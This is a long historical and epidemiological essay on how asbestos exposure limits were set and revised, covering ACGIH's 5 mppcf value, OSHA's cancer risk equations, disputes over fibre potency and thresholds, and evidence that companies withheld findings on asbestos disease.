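Selikoff and colleagues did not know how much the dead men had smoked. They interviewed 320 of the survivors and found that in every age group, a larger share of them had smoked cigarettes than of men in general. They estimated that if every insulator had smoked at least a pack a day, the group's lung cancer rate would have been about 3.4 times the national rate. The observed rate was twice that, so smoking could explain only part of the excess.

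Selikoff and colleagues gave no dust counts, so their study did not show what happens to a man who works at 5 mppcf. They described the men's exposure as intermittent, in conditions ranging from very dusty to nearly clean, and the insulation often contained only 2 to 20% asbestos. Castleman and Ziem write that the insulators' average exposure was of the same order as the limit, and that nearly half of them were dying of occupational cancer or asbestosis. The 1964 paper supports a lower share. Excess deaths from lung, pleural and digestive cancers, plus those from asbestosis, come to about 70 of the 255 deaths, or 27%, and to 39% in the last five years of the study.

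### The number on the list

Castleman and Ziem trace the 5 mppcf value through ACGIH's annual lists from 1946 to 1970. In 1962, seven years after Doll's paper, ACGIH's published reasons for the value still concerned only asbestosis. ACGIH acknowledged that counting every particle measured even that risk only indirectly, because long fibres mattered much more than other dust.

ACGIH treated other carcinogens the same way. Its early lists included arsenic and chromates, and Castleman and Ziem find no sign that it based either limit on cancer. In 1948 ACGIH raised the arsenic limit fivefold without explanation, the same year a British study found strong evidence of skin and lung cancer among workers who made arsenical sheep dip.

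Herbert Stokinger, who chaired the committee that set the limits, said in 1969 that the committee's greatest problem was the lack of good industrial data. That was a fair complaint about most chemicals, because no federal agency regulated general industry until 1971, state agencies had few staff, and companies did not have to share what they knew. But for asbestos, Doll's study had been in print for 14 years and Selikoff's for five.

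### The reasons for doubt

In 1964 some investigators still regarded the link between asbestosis and lung cancer as unproved. Selikoff and colleagues summarised their objections. Doctors were more likely to perform autopsies on unusual and complicated cases, so autopsy records might exaggerate how often the two diseases occurred together. The records also covered only people who had died, so they could not represent a whole workforce. The case series were small, some diagnoses had not been confirmed under the microscope, and few authors recorded smoking or exposure.

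These were reasonable criticisms of Lynch and Smith, and partly of Merewether. They apply much less to Doll, who followed a defined group of workers and found 11 lung cancers, all confirmed under the microscope. Smoking remained a gap in his study, but a calculation by Selikoff and colleagues for American men suggests that even universal heavy smoking would produce only a three- or fourfold excess of lung cancer, and Doll had found a more than tenfold excess. After 1955 a sceptic could still argue that the risk applied only to long service in very dusty factories, but it was much harder to argue that there was no risk.

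Doctors were also generally reluctant to accept that something in the workplace could cause cancer deep in the body. In his lecture, Doll gives the example of the miners of Schneeberg and Jáchymov in central Europe, about half of whom died of lung cancer. Many experts blamed silicosis in an inbred population. Someone suggested radiation as the cause in 1921, but others resisted the idea until after 1945.

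All these doubts lasted longer because asbestos cancers develop decades after exposure. American industry greatly expanded its use of asbestos during the Second World War, and most of the resulting cancers could not appear before the 1960s.

### Would preventing asbestosis have prevented cancer?

If lung cancer in asbestos workers arises only in scarred lungs, a limit that prevents scarring also prevents the cancer, and ACGIH had no reason to set a separate limit for cancer. Much of the early evidence fitted this idea. Lynch and Smith's patient had asbestosis, as did all 11 men who died of lung cancer in Doll's study, and German insurers paid for lung cancer only when the worker also had asbestosis.

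Most of this evidence came from people whom doctors had selected because they had asbestosis. The inspectorate's file therefore could not include workers who had lung cancer but no scarring, however many there were. Doll's group was not selected this way, but all its members had worked in heavy dust for at least 20 years, so many of those without cancer probably had scarring too.

Better evidence for the idea came in 1987, when a team that included Selikoff reported on 138 insulators with lung cancer and found scarring under the microscope in every one. Since the team examined only men with cancer, the finding does not show how many insulators without cancer had the same scarring. In 18% of the men, the scarring did not show on X-ray, so a company doctor relying on X-rays, the usual check for asbestosis, would have missed them.

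*Vermiculite, Respiratory Disease, and Asbestos Exposure in Libby, Montana*, a later study, gives evidence that a dose of asbestos too small to cause fatal asbestosis can still cause cancer. It compares doses among workers at a vermiculite mine whose ore contained asbestos. The median dose was 228.4 fibre-years for men who died with asbestosis, 145.1 for those with mesothelioma and 28.2 for those with lung cancer. The lung cancer figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of those men would have developed lung cancer from smoking anyway and the median for all the men who died was 21.0. Mesothelioma has few other causes, so the difference between its median and the asbestosis median is stronger evidence.

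*Exposure–Response Analyses of Asbestos and Lung Cancer Subtypes in a Pooled Analysis* combines studies that compared people with and without lung cancer. After adjustment for smoking and other hazardous jobs, men who had ever worked with asbestos had about 1.24 times the usual odds of lung cancer. The odds were higher in every dose group except the lowest, which had a total exposure below 0.5 fibre-years. A worker exposed at the old limit of 5 mppcf would reach 0.5 fibre-years within two weeks, whether that limit is converted to 30 f/cc or 18 f/cc. Because exposure was estimated from job histories, the analysis cannot rule out slight lung scarring in the men who fell ill. It also found no increase among women, who were fewer and less heavily exposed. Still, lung cancer was more common among men at doses far below those that usually cause asbestosis.

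Even if cancer did require scarring, the 5 mppcf limit would have protected workers from cancer only if it prevented scarring. Castleman and Ziem point out that the 1938 survey on which ACGIH based the limit had found early to moderate asbestosis in workers whose total exposure was below 50 mppcf-years. Someone working at the limit reaches that total in ten years. A hygienist who believed that preventing asbestosis would prevent cancer therefore had a reason to lower the limit.

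### How far did experts agree?

Manufacturers sued for damages often argue that they expected exposure to stay below the TLV, and that this was considered safe. The argument is stronger if doctors and hygienists at the time broadly agreed that such exposure was safe.

By the 1940s doctors generally accepted that asbestos dust caused asbestosis, and textbooks of public health and industrial medicine had listed it as a work hazard since the 1930s. Government agencies used the limit of 5 million particles per cubic foot, and the wartime shipyard survey treated counts below it as a sign of good control. ACGIH's lists of exposure limits influenced regulators in 14 countries in Europe and Asia. West Germany adopted the lists in 1955, although German insurers had been compensating asbestos workers for lung cancer since at least 1939.

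Such adoptions are a poor guide to how many people had examined the evidence. A government that copied the list adopted hundreds of limits at once, and every copy of the asbestos limit rested on the same 1938 survey. When German authorities later reviewed 150 of their own limits, they concluded that fewer than a tenth had sufficient support from animal tests and workplace experience.

Castleman and Ziem write that Leroy Gardner, Arthur Vorwald and Anthony Lanza, the leading medical consultants to the American industry, never regarded 5 mppcf as safe. Vorwald sat on the ACGIH committee from 1951 to 1956. Castleman and Ziem add that company executives and health officials in several countries expressed similar doubts, publicly and privately, from the 1940s to the 1960s. For this they rely on an earlier book by Castleman and do not quote the public statements, so their article does not show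 how much of the doubt was in print, where it could have changed other people's minds.

There was no agreement that workers were safe from cancer, and until 1964 there was no general agreement that asbestos caused it. "Medical consensus" fairly describes what doctors thought about asbestosis, but not the 5 mppcf limit, because wide use of the limit did not mean wide endorsement. ACGIH itself had never stated that the limit protected anyone from cancer.

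### New York, October 1964

The New York Academy of Sciences' *Biological Effects of Asbestos* collects the papers of a conference the academy held on 19–21 October 1964, with partial funding from the National Institutes of Health. Selikoff and colleagues presented their work on insulators. Philip Enterline reported on deaths among workers who made asbestos products, and others described dust measurements and the costs of dust control. E. L. Schall's paper directly criticised the American limit. Castleman and Ziem write that speakers from government and industry repeatedly criticised it.

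According to Corn and Corn, the international investigators at the meeting reached a consensus that asbestos causes lung cancer. But Tweedale describes how Turner & Newall physicians and engineers used the Rochdale data to present asbestos textiles as a trade that was overcoming its dangers. British government figures at the same conference showed lung cancer rising among asbestos workers in general, many of whom, such as insulators, the Rochdale study did not cover.

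The subject also reached the general public within two weeks, when Science News published *Danger of Lung Cancer in Asbestos Workers* (1964). A working group of the International Union Against Cancer recommended further research, which led to the study of the Quebec miners. IARC (1973) later published progress reports on the research.

ACGIH kept its limit at 5 mppcf. A defender could say that the conference had proved a hazard without finding a safe dose, and so had given the committee no number to replace the old one. But ACGIH could have dropped the unsafe limit and said that it knew of no safe level, which it came close to doing four years later for one type of asbestos.

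### The crocidolite proposal of 1968

In 1968 the committee circulated a list of changes it was considering and invited comments. It proposed to keep the asbestos limit at 5 mppcf, which it called satisfactory for controlling exposure to most forms of the mineral, but to make an exception for crocidolite. In the notice, which Castleman and Ziem reproduce, the committee wrote that crocidolite caused mesothelioma as well as scarring and that "no safe limit can be established" for it until better data arrived. It said workers exposed to crocidolite should wear helmets supplied with clean air.

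The committee dropped the idea before it published the 1968 list, and Castleman and Ziem do not say why. Its next proposals covered all types of asbestos together, and it did not set separate values until 1980.

In its draft proposal, the committee was willing to declare that a material had no safe limit and to recommend breathing equipment instead. It had the same grounds for doing so with lung cancer, since no one had identified a safe level for that disease either. Doll had found a large excess of lung cancer 13 years earlier at Rochdale, which used mainly chrysotile, although the company later reported small amounts of crocidolite (blue asbestos). The draft treated mesothelioma as a problem of blue asbestos and left lung cancer out.

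Britain replaced its old approach with the British Occupational Hygiene Society's 1968 standard of 2 fibers per cubic centimeter, which aimed to keep the risk of asbestosis to about 1% over a working life. Tweedale notes that the society did not estimate how well the standard protected against cancer. In its 1971 review, the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists acknowledged a "very real probability" that a limit of 5 million particles per cubic foot did not fully protect workers over a lifetime.

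## How much risk remains at a given exposure limit

ACGIH presented 5 mppcf as a level at which workers would stay well. The British Occupational Hygiene Society was more candid about its own limit, and said that it accepted a risk of asbestosis (lung scarring) of about 1% over a working life. According to *Asbestos and disease*, a 2024 review, the society estimated that workers would reach this risk after a total exposure of 100 fibre-years. Someone who works for 50 years reaches that total at an average of 2 f/cc, so the society recommended a limit of 2 f/cc. Britain adopted this limit in its Asbestos Regulations of 1969, and several other countries copied it, including Sweden in 1974.

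The data came from Turner & Newall, and Tweedale describes the society as an unofficial body made up mostly of industry physicians and scientists. Few of the company's workers had been there long enough for a risk as small as 1% to show. One per cent of the 198 men who had worked at Rochdale for 20 years or more by 1961 is about two men, so one extra diagnosis would raise the estimate by half.

### The revision of the British standard

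Julian Peto, the statistician who joined Doll's unit in 1974 and took over the Rochdale study, tried to relate deaths at the factory to the amount of dust. In 1978 he published an estimate that included cancer, which the society had left out. He calculated that if excess cancer deaths rise in proportion to dust, about 10% of male asbestos workers might eventually die of an asbestos disease after 50 years at 2 f/cc. By comparison, the society had accepted that 1% might develop scarring.

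Peto warned that his prediction depended on several assumptions and on small numbers from a single factory. The dust estimates were the weakest part, because the factory had no reliable measurements from before the 1960s. Peto thought that average counts after 1931 had never exceeded 15 f/cc. The company thought they had been much higher, with averages of up to 26 f/cc in some jobs even in 1972. The disagreement mattered because if more dust had caused the same number of deaths, each fibre was less dangerous and the 2 f/cc limit looked safer. But even if the men had breathed twice as much dust as Peto assumed, the risk at 2 f/cc would have been about 5%.

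The standard also seems to have missed its own target for asbestosis. In 1979 Berry and colleagues studied 379 men at an asbestos textile factory. According to OSHA, at 37 fibre-years 1% of the men had crepitations, crackling breath sounds that are an early sign of scarring. Spread over 50 years, that exposure averages 0.74 f/cc, about a third of the limit.

The true figure was probably worse, because many cases appear late. In Finkelstein's study of workers at an Ontario asbestos-cement factory, 59% of asbestosis cases appeared at least 25 years after first exposure. A companion study of Berry's factory had followed its workers for an average of only 16 years. OSHA used Finkelstein's data to estimate that 5% of workers exposed to 2 f/cc for 45 years would develop disabling asbestosis. That may be too high, since autopsies showed that many of the Ontario men also had silicosis, and OSHA's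 estimates from different groups of workers varied about threefold. Even a third of that estimate would exceed the 1% that the society had accepted.

In a private letter to a trade unionist, Peto called the standard "wildly wrong". He later regretted having made the point "far too obliquely" in print. But he told the company in 1979 that he had always thought a risk of 1% or 2% "quite acceptable". Tweedale replies that scientists, industry and government were deciding what risks other people should bear, and that their training gave them no special qualification to do so. Peto and the society disagreed much more about the size of the risk than about how much risk a worker should have to accept.

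### Two equations

Regulators now estimate the cancer risk at a given limit with two equations, one for lung cancer and one for mesothelioma. OSHA published its versions in the 1986 rule and used them again in 1994. The equation for lung cancer is

lung cancer death rate = R × (1 + K_L × f × d)

R is the death rate the same people would have had without asbestos. The concentration f is in f/cc, and d is the number of years of exposure, counting only exposure at least 10 years ago. The product f × d is the worker's total dose in fibre-years. K_L measures how potent the asbestos is. OSHA set it at 0.01, so each fibre-year adds 1% of the lung cancer risk without exposure, and 100 fibre-years double the risk. The part in brackets is the relative risk, the worker's risk divided by that of a similar unexposed person.

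A multiple of the ordinary rate would not work for mesothelioma, because the disease is so rare without asbestos that R is close to zero. The second equation gives the death rate directly:

mesothelioma death rate = K_M × f × [(t − 10)³ − (t − 10 − d)³]

Here t is the number of years since the worker was first exposed, f is again the concentration, and d is the length of exposure in years. K_M is the potency constant, which OSHA set at 1 × 10⁻⁸. The rate is zero for the first 10 years, then grows with the cube of the time since those 10 years ended, so it is eight times as high 30 years after first exposure as it is after 20. The second cube takes effect 10 years after exposure stops and subtracts the risk that continued exposure would have added.

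Suppose a man starts work at 25 and breathes 2 f/cc for 20 years. His dose is 40 fibre-years, so his relative risk of lung cancer is 1 + 0.01 × 40, or 1.4. At 65, 40 years after he started, the difference between the two cubes in the mesothelioma formula is 30³ − 10³, or 26,000. Multiplying this by 2 and by 10⁻⁸ gives 0.00052, or 52 mesothelioma deaths a year among 100,000 such men. At 0.1 f/cc, both excess risks are a twentieth as large.

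| | 2 f/cc for 20 years | 0.1 f/cc for 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total dose, fibre-years | 40 | 2 |
| Relative risk of lung cancer | 1.40 | 1.02 |
| Mesothelioma deaths a year per 100,000, aged 55 | 16 | 0.8 |
| The same, aged 65 | 52 | 2.6 |
| The same, aged 75 | 112 | 5.6 |
| Extra lung cancer deaths per 1,000, lifetime | 27 | 1.4 |
| Mesothelioma deaths per 1,000, lifetime | 14 | 0.7 |

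OSHA calculated the lifetime figures by adding up the risk in five-year age bands. They imply that about 7% of men would have died of lung cancer without any asbestos exposure, at the American rates of 1977. The extra lung cancer deaths from asbestos are a fraction of this baseline, so they depend heavily on smoking. At 40 fibre-years, a man with a tenth of the ordinary lung cancer risk, as a lifelong non-smoker might have, would have an extra lung cancer risk below 3 in 1,000. His risk of mesothelioma would still be 14 in 1,000, because smoking does not affect it.

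Kenny Crump, a statistician who testified for an industry group, the Asbestos Information Association, objected that OSHA was blaming asbestos for deaths that smoking had helped cause. According to Martonik and colleagues, OSHA held that employers had to protect smokers too.

### What the American limits leave

OSHA made the same calculation for careers of 1, 20 and 45 years. It added digestive cancers, assuming that their number equals 10% of the extra lung cancers. The table gives OSHA's totals per 1,000 workers who start at age 25.

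| Concentration | 1 year | 20 years | 45 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 f/cc | 0.15 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| 0.2 f/cc | 0.3 | 4.5 | 6.7 |
| 0.5 f/cc | 0.7 | 11 | 17 |
| 2 f/cc | 3.0 | 44 | 64 |
| 5 f/cc | 7.4 | 105 | 149 |

On these figures, 45 years of exposure at 5 f/cc, OSHA's limit from 1972 to 1976, would have killed about one worker in seven. The same period at 10 f/cc, the highest concentration in OSHA's calculation, would have killed more than one in four. ACGIH's old limit of 5 mppcf equals 18 or 30 f/cc, depending on the conversion.

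In a 1980 decision about benzene, the Supreme Court required OSHA to show that a risk was significant before regulating it, which is why OSHA had to produce numbers like these. The court suggested, as an example, that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death significant. The risk at 0.2 f/cc, 6.7 deaths per 1,000, was too high by that standard, as OSHA acknowledged when it adopted the limit in 1986. (Martonik and colleagues give about 3 per 1,000 for 0.2 f/cc, but that is close to the rule's figure for 0.1.) OSHA set no lower limit because it judged 0.2 f/cc to be the lowest level that workplaces in both general industry and construction could feasibly reach.

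The building unions had asked for 0.1 f/cc, and they and the manufacturers went to court. In 1988 the federal appeals court in Washington told OSHA to explain why 0.1 was not achievable when most asbestos-exposed workers were car mechanics who already breathed less than that while cleaning brakes. OSHA adopted 0.1 f/cc in 1994. In a May 1999 letter, OSHA wrote that it still stood by its estimates of the deaths that would still occur at that limit.

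In a second letter, from July, OSHA (1999) explained that it stopped at 0.1 because nobody could reliably measure lower levels under workplace conditions, although employers could feasibly reach them. It therefore added rules that apply whatever the measured exposure, such as wetting the material and cleaning up with filtered vacuum cleaners. OSHA expected these rules to cut the remaining risk very substantially, but could not say by how much. The recipient had also asked at what level illness would practically disappear, and OSHA replied that it had not analysed the question because it did not need to.

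The industry group argued that OSHA's estimates applied to almost no actual workers, because few people spend 45 years in asbestos work and average exposure was usually a quarter of the limit or less. Assuming a quarter of the 45 years at a quarter of the limit, it put the real risk at a sixteenth of OSHA's figure. OSHA agreed that many workers breathed less asbestos than the limit allowed, but the law required it to protect someone with regular exposure for a whole working life.

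OSHA's reply about time is stronger. Cutting a career from 45 years to 20 removes 56% of the exposure but only 31% of the cancer deaths. In the second equation, exposure early in life has the longest time to act, so the last 25 years of a 45-year career add only about a tenth to the mesothelioma deaths. High turnover can therefore cause more deaths. One man who works at 2 f/cc for 45 years has a 6.4% chance of dying of an asbestos cancer. If 45 men each worked at that level for one year at the age of 25, the expected number of deaths among them would be 0.13, about twice the 0.064 expected for the one man.

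The constants are uncertain. OSHA calculated K_L separately for eight groups of workers and got values from 0.0006 to 0.048, an eightyfold range. It used the geometric mean, 0.01, which keeps one or two extreme values from dominating. It left out miners and millers, whose risk per fibre seemed lower, perhaps because more of the fibres in their air were too coarse to inhale.

OSHA thought that the true lung cancer constant, K_L, could lie between 0.003 and 0.03. (One passage in the 1986 rule gives the upper figure as 0.3, and the July letter repeats it, but this looks like a misprint.) If the mesothelioma constant, K_M, is unchanged, the estimate of 3.4 deaths per 1,000 at 0.1 f/cc could be as low as 1.6 or as high as 8.4. Crump, the industry's expert, wanted to drop two studies whose dust levels investigators had estimated from other workplaces, and he used a K_L of 0.0065. For workers exposed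 mainly to chrysotile, he preferred a K_M one-fifth of OSHA's. Together, his constants still give about 1.8 deaths per 1,000 after 45 years at 0.1 f/cc.

### How much the type of fibre matters

Crump's lower K_M started a larger dispute. He compared six groups of workers. K_M (in units of 10⁻⁸) was between 1 and 12 in the three groups with mixed or amphibole exposure, and between 0.07 and 0.7 in the three that had worked mainly with chrysotile. The averages differed about twentyfold. The highest chrysotile value came from Peto's Rochdale data, and the company later reported that the factory had used some crocidolite. If crocidolite caused some of the seven mesotheliomas there, the true difference is larger.

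William Nicholson, a colleague of Selikoff's at Mount Sinai, disagreed. For each group of workers he divided the number of pleural mesotheliomas by the number of excess lung cancers. The ratio was roughly the same for chrysotile, amosite and mixtures, and about twice as high for crocidolite. He concluded that there was no basis for claiming dramatic differences between the fibre types. But if chrysotile is much less likely than amosite to cause either cancer, the ratio could still be the same for both fibres, and his comparison would miss the difference.

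OSHA kept one constant for all asbestos types. It noted that the two chrysotile studies Crump had added contained only three mesotheliomas together. One study had a single death, so chance alone could make its estimate five times too low or many times too high. OSHA also expected most future exposure to come from removing old insulation, which generally contains amphiboles. IARC had been moving in the same direction. Its 1973 monograph treated the risk to chrysotile workers as small compared with the risk to crocidolite workers, but its 1977 monograph no longer did.

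Later analyses pooled more groups of workers and found larger differences. Hodgson and Darnton published the most influential one in 2000. *Fiber burden and asbestos-related diseases*, a review of earlier reviews, gives their estimate of the ratio of mesothelioma risk from chrysotile, amosite and crocidolite as 1 to 100 to 500. Schachtman Law cites a 2018 analysis in which Garabrant and Pastula estimated the ratio at 1 to 83 to 376.

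Berman and Crump (2008) counted only fibres longer than 10 micrometres and sorted them by thickness. Their best estimates of K_M were between 20 and 32 for amphiboles and almost zero for chrysotile, with upper bounds for chrysotile of about 0.3. They rejected the hypothesis that the two kinds are equally potent. The three analyses draw largely on the same groups of workers, so they support one another less than three independent analyses would.

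The risk that remains at a given limit depends heavily on these ratios. Hodgson and Darnton estimate that each fibre-year of exposure causes mesothelioma deaths equal to 0.51% of all expected deaths for crocidolite, 0.10% for amosite and 0.001% for chrysotile. The table applies these figures to a dose of 4.5 fibre-years, or 45 years at 0.1 f/cc, and compares the results with OSHA's estimate.

| Estimate | Mesothelioma deaths per 1,000 after 45 years at 0.1 f/cc |
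| --- | --- |
| OSHA, all types | 0.8 |
| Hodgson and Darnton, crocidolite | 23 |
| Hodgson and Darnton, amosite | 4.5 |
| Hodgson and Darnton, chrysotile | 0.045 |

The chrysotile figure makes up most of the 0.067 cancers per 1,000 that Nolan and Schachtman gave the EPA in 2026. If Hodgson and Darnton are right, the American limit is very strict for chrysotile and far too loose for crocidolite. The difference in potency is smaller for lung cancer, for which Hodgson and Darnton estimate that chrysotile is between a tenth and a fiftieth as potent as the amphiboles.

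Baur and Frank reject these comparisons. They argue that Hodgson and Darnton, and Berman and Crump, misclassified the workers' exposure, and that chrysotile caused at least as many cancers as crocidolite in animal experiments by Wagner and others. They also point to industry connections. The building-products company Georgia-Pacific paid for work by Berman and others that a New York court described as "seeding" the scientific literature, and Crump had testified for manufacturers. Hodgson and Darnton, however, worked for the British government.

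The objection about exposure has some basis. One of the main groups of amosite workers worked at a factory in Paterson, New Jersey, that had no dust measurements, so researchers borrowed readings taken more than 20 years later at similar plants in Texas and Pennsylvania. Morton Corn, who had worked on dust control at both, called the Texas plant one of the most contaminated asbestos factories he had ever been in. Errors like this could easily change a ratio by a factor of two or five, but they would have to be enormous, and nearly all in the same direction, to produce a hundredfold difference where none exists.

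The animal evidence is harder to apply to people. Chrysotile has a half-life in the lung of a few months, which is a large part of a rat's life of two or three years. The difference between a fibre that dissolves slowly and one that never dissolves is therefore small in a rat but large in a person, who has 40 years in which to develop mesothelioma.

The difference in risk between crocidolite and amosite may come partly from how hygienists count fibres. *Pleural mesothelioma and lung cancer risks in relation to occupational history*, a British study of asbestos in people's lungs, estimates that a crocidolite fibre carries about 1.3 times the risk of an amosite fibre when both are counted with an electron microscope. An ordinary microscope shows about 75% of amosite fibres but only 38% of the thinner crocidolite ones. The ratio per fibre that a hygienist can count is therefore about 2.6, with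 a range of 0.8 to 6.6 that includes Hodgson and Darnton's figure of 5. Baur and Frank's objection to lung counts is a good reason to distrust what the study implies about chrysotile, but it hardly affects this comparison, because amosite and crocidolite both persist in the lung.

On balance, there is strong evidence that amphiboles cause far more mesothelioma per fibre than chrysotile. The size of the ratio is uncertain because the risk from chrysotile, its denominator, is so small that the estimate depends on a handful of deaths. Even Schachtman, who favours separate limits, says that the "1" in these ratios, which represents chrysotile, is in doubt.

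### Is there a dose with no risk?

Both equations are linear in the concentration, so they give some risk at every dose above zero. OSHA's case for linearity is stronger for lung cancer than for mesothelioma. In three studies, lung cancer rose in a straight line with dose over at least a tenfold range. Crump himself also put forward a theoretical argument. Smoking and other causes already produce lung cancer in people never exposed to asbestos. If asbestos adds to the same process, a small extra dose should produce a few extra cancers, because the process is already under way and has no threshold left to cross.

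That argument fails for mesothelioma, because there is little or no background disease for asbestos to add to. The data do not establish the shape of the dose-response curve either. Crump fitted three curves to Finkelstein's figures, which covered only nine mesotheliomas. A straight line fitted slightly better than a curve that rises with the square of the dose, and even a cubic curve was compatible with the data. Both curved lines would predict much less risk at low doses than the straight line.

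Nicholson pointed out that the error could also go the other way. Mesothelioma may arise from fibres that pass through the lung wall to the lining of the chest. If heavy exposure scars the lung enough that fewer fibres get through, a line extrapolated from data on heavily exposed workers would understate the risk to people with lower exposure. He admitted that this was speculation, and said the theories behind Crump's curves were speculation too.

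The closest thing to direct evidence comes from the Paterson factory, where 820 men made amosite insulation, typically for less than two years. Seidman and colleagues grouped them by estimated dose. Among the men with less than 6 fibre-years of exposure, 14 died of lung cancer, compared with 5.3 expected. A worker exposed at the British limit of 2 f/cc would reach 6 fibre-years in three years.

This makes a high threshold for amosite unlikely, but it does not rule out a low one. The average concentration in the factory was about 50 f/cc, so a man could collect 6 fibre-years there in about six weeks. Under both equations, a short, heavy exposure does the same harm as a long, light one with the same total. A supporter of a threshold could answer that the dust overwhelmed these men's lungs, which might have cleared the same amount if it had arrived over decades. The excess also did not shrink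 towards zero at the lowest doses, as it would if it were proportional to dose. Seidman thought that errors in the dust estimates could not explain this, because the dust would have had to be too thick for the men to see each other at the next bench.

Studying people who have worked only at low concentrations could settle the question, but OSHA said in its July letter that this would take an extremely large group and a very long wait. At the 2 fibre-years in the worked example, OSHA's equation predicts a relative risk of lung cancer of 1.02. To have a good chance of detecting that 2% excess, a study would need about 20,000 lung cancer deaths, which means following some 280,000 men for the rest of their lives.

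Even a study of that size could not establish the cause. Suppose that 30% of a workforce smoke and that smokers have ten times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers (figures invented for illustration). One more smoker in every 100 men would raise the group's lung cancer rate by 2.4%, more than the asbestos would. No record of workers' smoking is that accurate, so a bigger study would not help.

Mesothelioma is easier to detect because it has so few other causes. A study of realistic size might succeed for amphiboles, but the expected number of cases is too small for chrysotile. Hodgson and Darnton's estimate implies 0.2 mesotheliomas among 10,000 men with 2 fibre-years of exposure each. A study of those men would have about an 82% chance of finding no cases, the same result it would give if a threshold existed.

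Errors in old dust records also make a threshold harder to detect. If there were a real threshold at 20 fibre-years, some men recorded at 5 would in fact have breathed 30, and their cancers would seem to show a risk below the threshold. NIOSH said only that the data provided "no evidence for a threshold", which leaves open the possibility that one exists but has not been found. In 1980 a joint working group of NIOSH and OSHA went further and, according to NIOSH, reconfirmed that there was no safe limit for asbestos.

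In 2025, Case and colleagues proposed a practical threshold of 18 to 50 fibre-years for mesothelioma in the Quebec miners, but a weak carcinogen with no threshold would also produce almost no cases at these doses. If there is no threshold and Hodgson and Darnton's estimate is right, men with less than 18 fibre-years, averaging 9, would have about one mesothelioma per 11,000 men. The entire Quebec cohort, including the most heavily exposed men, was roughly that size. Men with less than 50 fibre-years, averaging 25, would have about one per 4,000.

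## What companies knew, funded and withheld

The companies that sold asbestos paid for much of the research on it, and some of their contracts let them decide what the researchers could publish. The people who relied on the old dust limits may have made an honest mistake, since a survey of workers with short service, or a cancer that takes 30 years to appear, can mislead an investigator. But the mistake was not entirely honest if the companies knew more than they disclosed.

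Most of what historians know about this comes from company files that lawsuits made public from the 1970s onwards. The famous documents are the executives' own words, but they are not a fair sample of what executives wrote, because lawyers for sick workers publicised the most damaging pages.

### Lanza's survey

In the early 1930s, Anthony Lanza, a physician at the Metropolitan Life Insurance Company, led a survey that found asbestosis in about 53% of workers with more than three years' exposure. A US government journal published it in 1935. According to *The Less Said About Asbestos, the Better*, an episode of the podcast Asbestos: A Conspiracy 4,500 Years in the Making, 87% of the long-serving workers had scarred lungs.

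Lawyers for Johns-Manville, a leading American asbestos company, asked for changes before the paper appeared. Lanza removed a sentence, which the podcast Asbestos: A Conspiracy 4,500 Years in the Making quotes as "It is possible for uncomplicated asbestosis to result fatally". The podcast is not a neutral source, since it features a lawyer who has worked on mesothelioma cases for over 30 years. But the company did have a motive, because a statement in a government journal that asbestosis could kill would have helped future plaintiffs. Anna Pirskowski had brought the first American asbestos lawsuit in 1929. She and ten other workers shared a $30,000 settlement, which barred their lawyer from taking any more asbestos cases.

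The deletion hid little from doctors. The British pathologist William Cooke had described a death from asbestosis in 1924 and again in 1927, and *Protecting the Workers* (Tweedale and Hansen, 1998) counts at least a dozen medical publications that discussed the disease in 1928 and 1929. Lanza's paper also kept the figure of 53%. But an employer or compensation official who read only that paper would have learned that asbestosis was common but not that it could be fatal.

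### The Simpson letters

Sumner Simpson was president of Raybestos-Manhattan, a competitor of Johns-Manville. His letters from the 1930s and 1940s became public in the late 1970s, and Common Dreams (2024) reproduces a 1978 press report that quotes them. In 1935 the editor of *Asbestos*, the industry's trade magazine, asked Simpson's permission to print an article on asbestosis. She reminded him that he had always wanted the magazine to publish nothing on the subject "for certain obvious reasons", and that it had respected his wishes.

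Five days later Simpson wrote to Vandiver Brown, Johns-Manville's attorney, that the magazine had been "very decent" about not running British articles on asbestosis, and that "the less said about asbestos the better off" the companies would be. The two men also agreed that the disease should receive "the minimum of publicity".

These letters are the clearest evidence of intent, because in them two competitors agreed to keep quiet about a disease they knew their product caused. The companies did not suppress any research, since the British articles were already in print and any doctor could find them in a medical library. The silence affected people who read the trade press, such as mill managers and customers, and through them the workers. The letters concern asbestosis, not cancer, so they cannot show that the companies knew the dust limit failed to protect against cancer.

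### Gardner's mice

The industry's most important research took place at the Saranac Laboratory in New York State, whose director, Leroy Gardner, was the leading American authority on dust diseases in animals. According to Asbestos: A Conspiracy 4,500 Years in the Making, nine companies signed a contract with the laboratory on 20 November 1936 and paid about $5,000 a year between them. The results would be the "property of those advancing the required funds", who would publish them "if deemed desirable".

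In 1943 Gardner reported to Johns-Manville that 81.8% of the mice he had exposed to chrysotile dust had developed tumours, a figure based on only 11 mice. *Chronology of Asbestos Cancer Discoveries* (Schepers, 1995) prints Gardner's handwritten notes on the animals. A court had entrusted the notes to Gerrit Schepers, who had directed Gardner's former laboratory in the 1950s.

| What Gardner's notes describe | Mice |
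| --- | --- |
| Lung cancer that had spread to the liver and spleen | 1 |
| Lung tumour, with many tumour masses in the abdomen | 1 |
| Possible sarcoma, with a question mark | 1 |
| Mass of uncertain type | 2 |
| Adenomas (benign growths) only | 4 |
| No tumour | 2 |

In 1993 the epidemiologist Philip Enterline questioned whether Gardner had found anything more than adenomas, which mice often develop without any exposure. Schepers replied that Gardner was a cautious and experienced pathologist, that he had called some of the tumours malignant, and that most of them were. The notes do not show that most were malignant. One mouse clearly had a malignant cancer and another probably did, but four had only benign growths. Popular accounts that say all nine mice had malignant tumours are also wrong.

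The experiment also had no control group, so Gardner compared the mice with the usual tumour rate for that type of mouse at his laboratory and found about six times as many tumours. Nine tumours in 11 mice is far too many to be due to chance if the usual rate was about 14%. But the earlier mice used for comparison may have lived for a shorter time or differed in some other way, and the mice he used were prone to tumours. Gardner wanted to repeat the work with a resistant strain and proper controls. Enterline thought this showed that he doubted his results, while Schepers thought he wanted to repeat the work because he took them seriously. His wish to repeat it is consistent with both views, since a careful scientist with a worrying result from a weak experiment would want to do a better one.

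According to the podcast, Gardner advised Brown in February 1943 to leave cancer out of the report he was preparing. So the first omission may have been Gardner's own idea, and a defensible one while he hoped to repeat the experiment.

### The paper of 1951

Gardner died in late 1946 and left a draft monograph on asbestos. Schepers recounts that the laboratory sent it to Kenneth Lynch, the pathologist who had reported the first lung cancer in an asbestos worker. Lynch recommended publishing it unchanged and could not understand why Arthur Vorwald, the new director, was reluctant to release the cancer findings.

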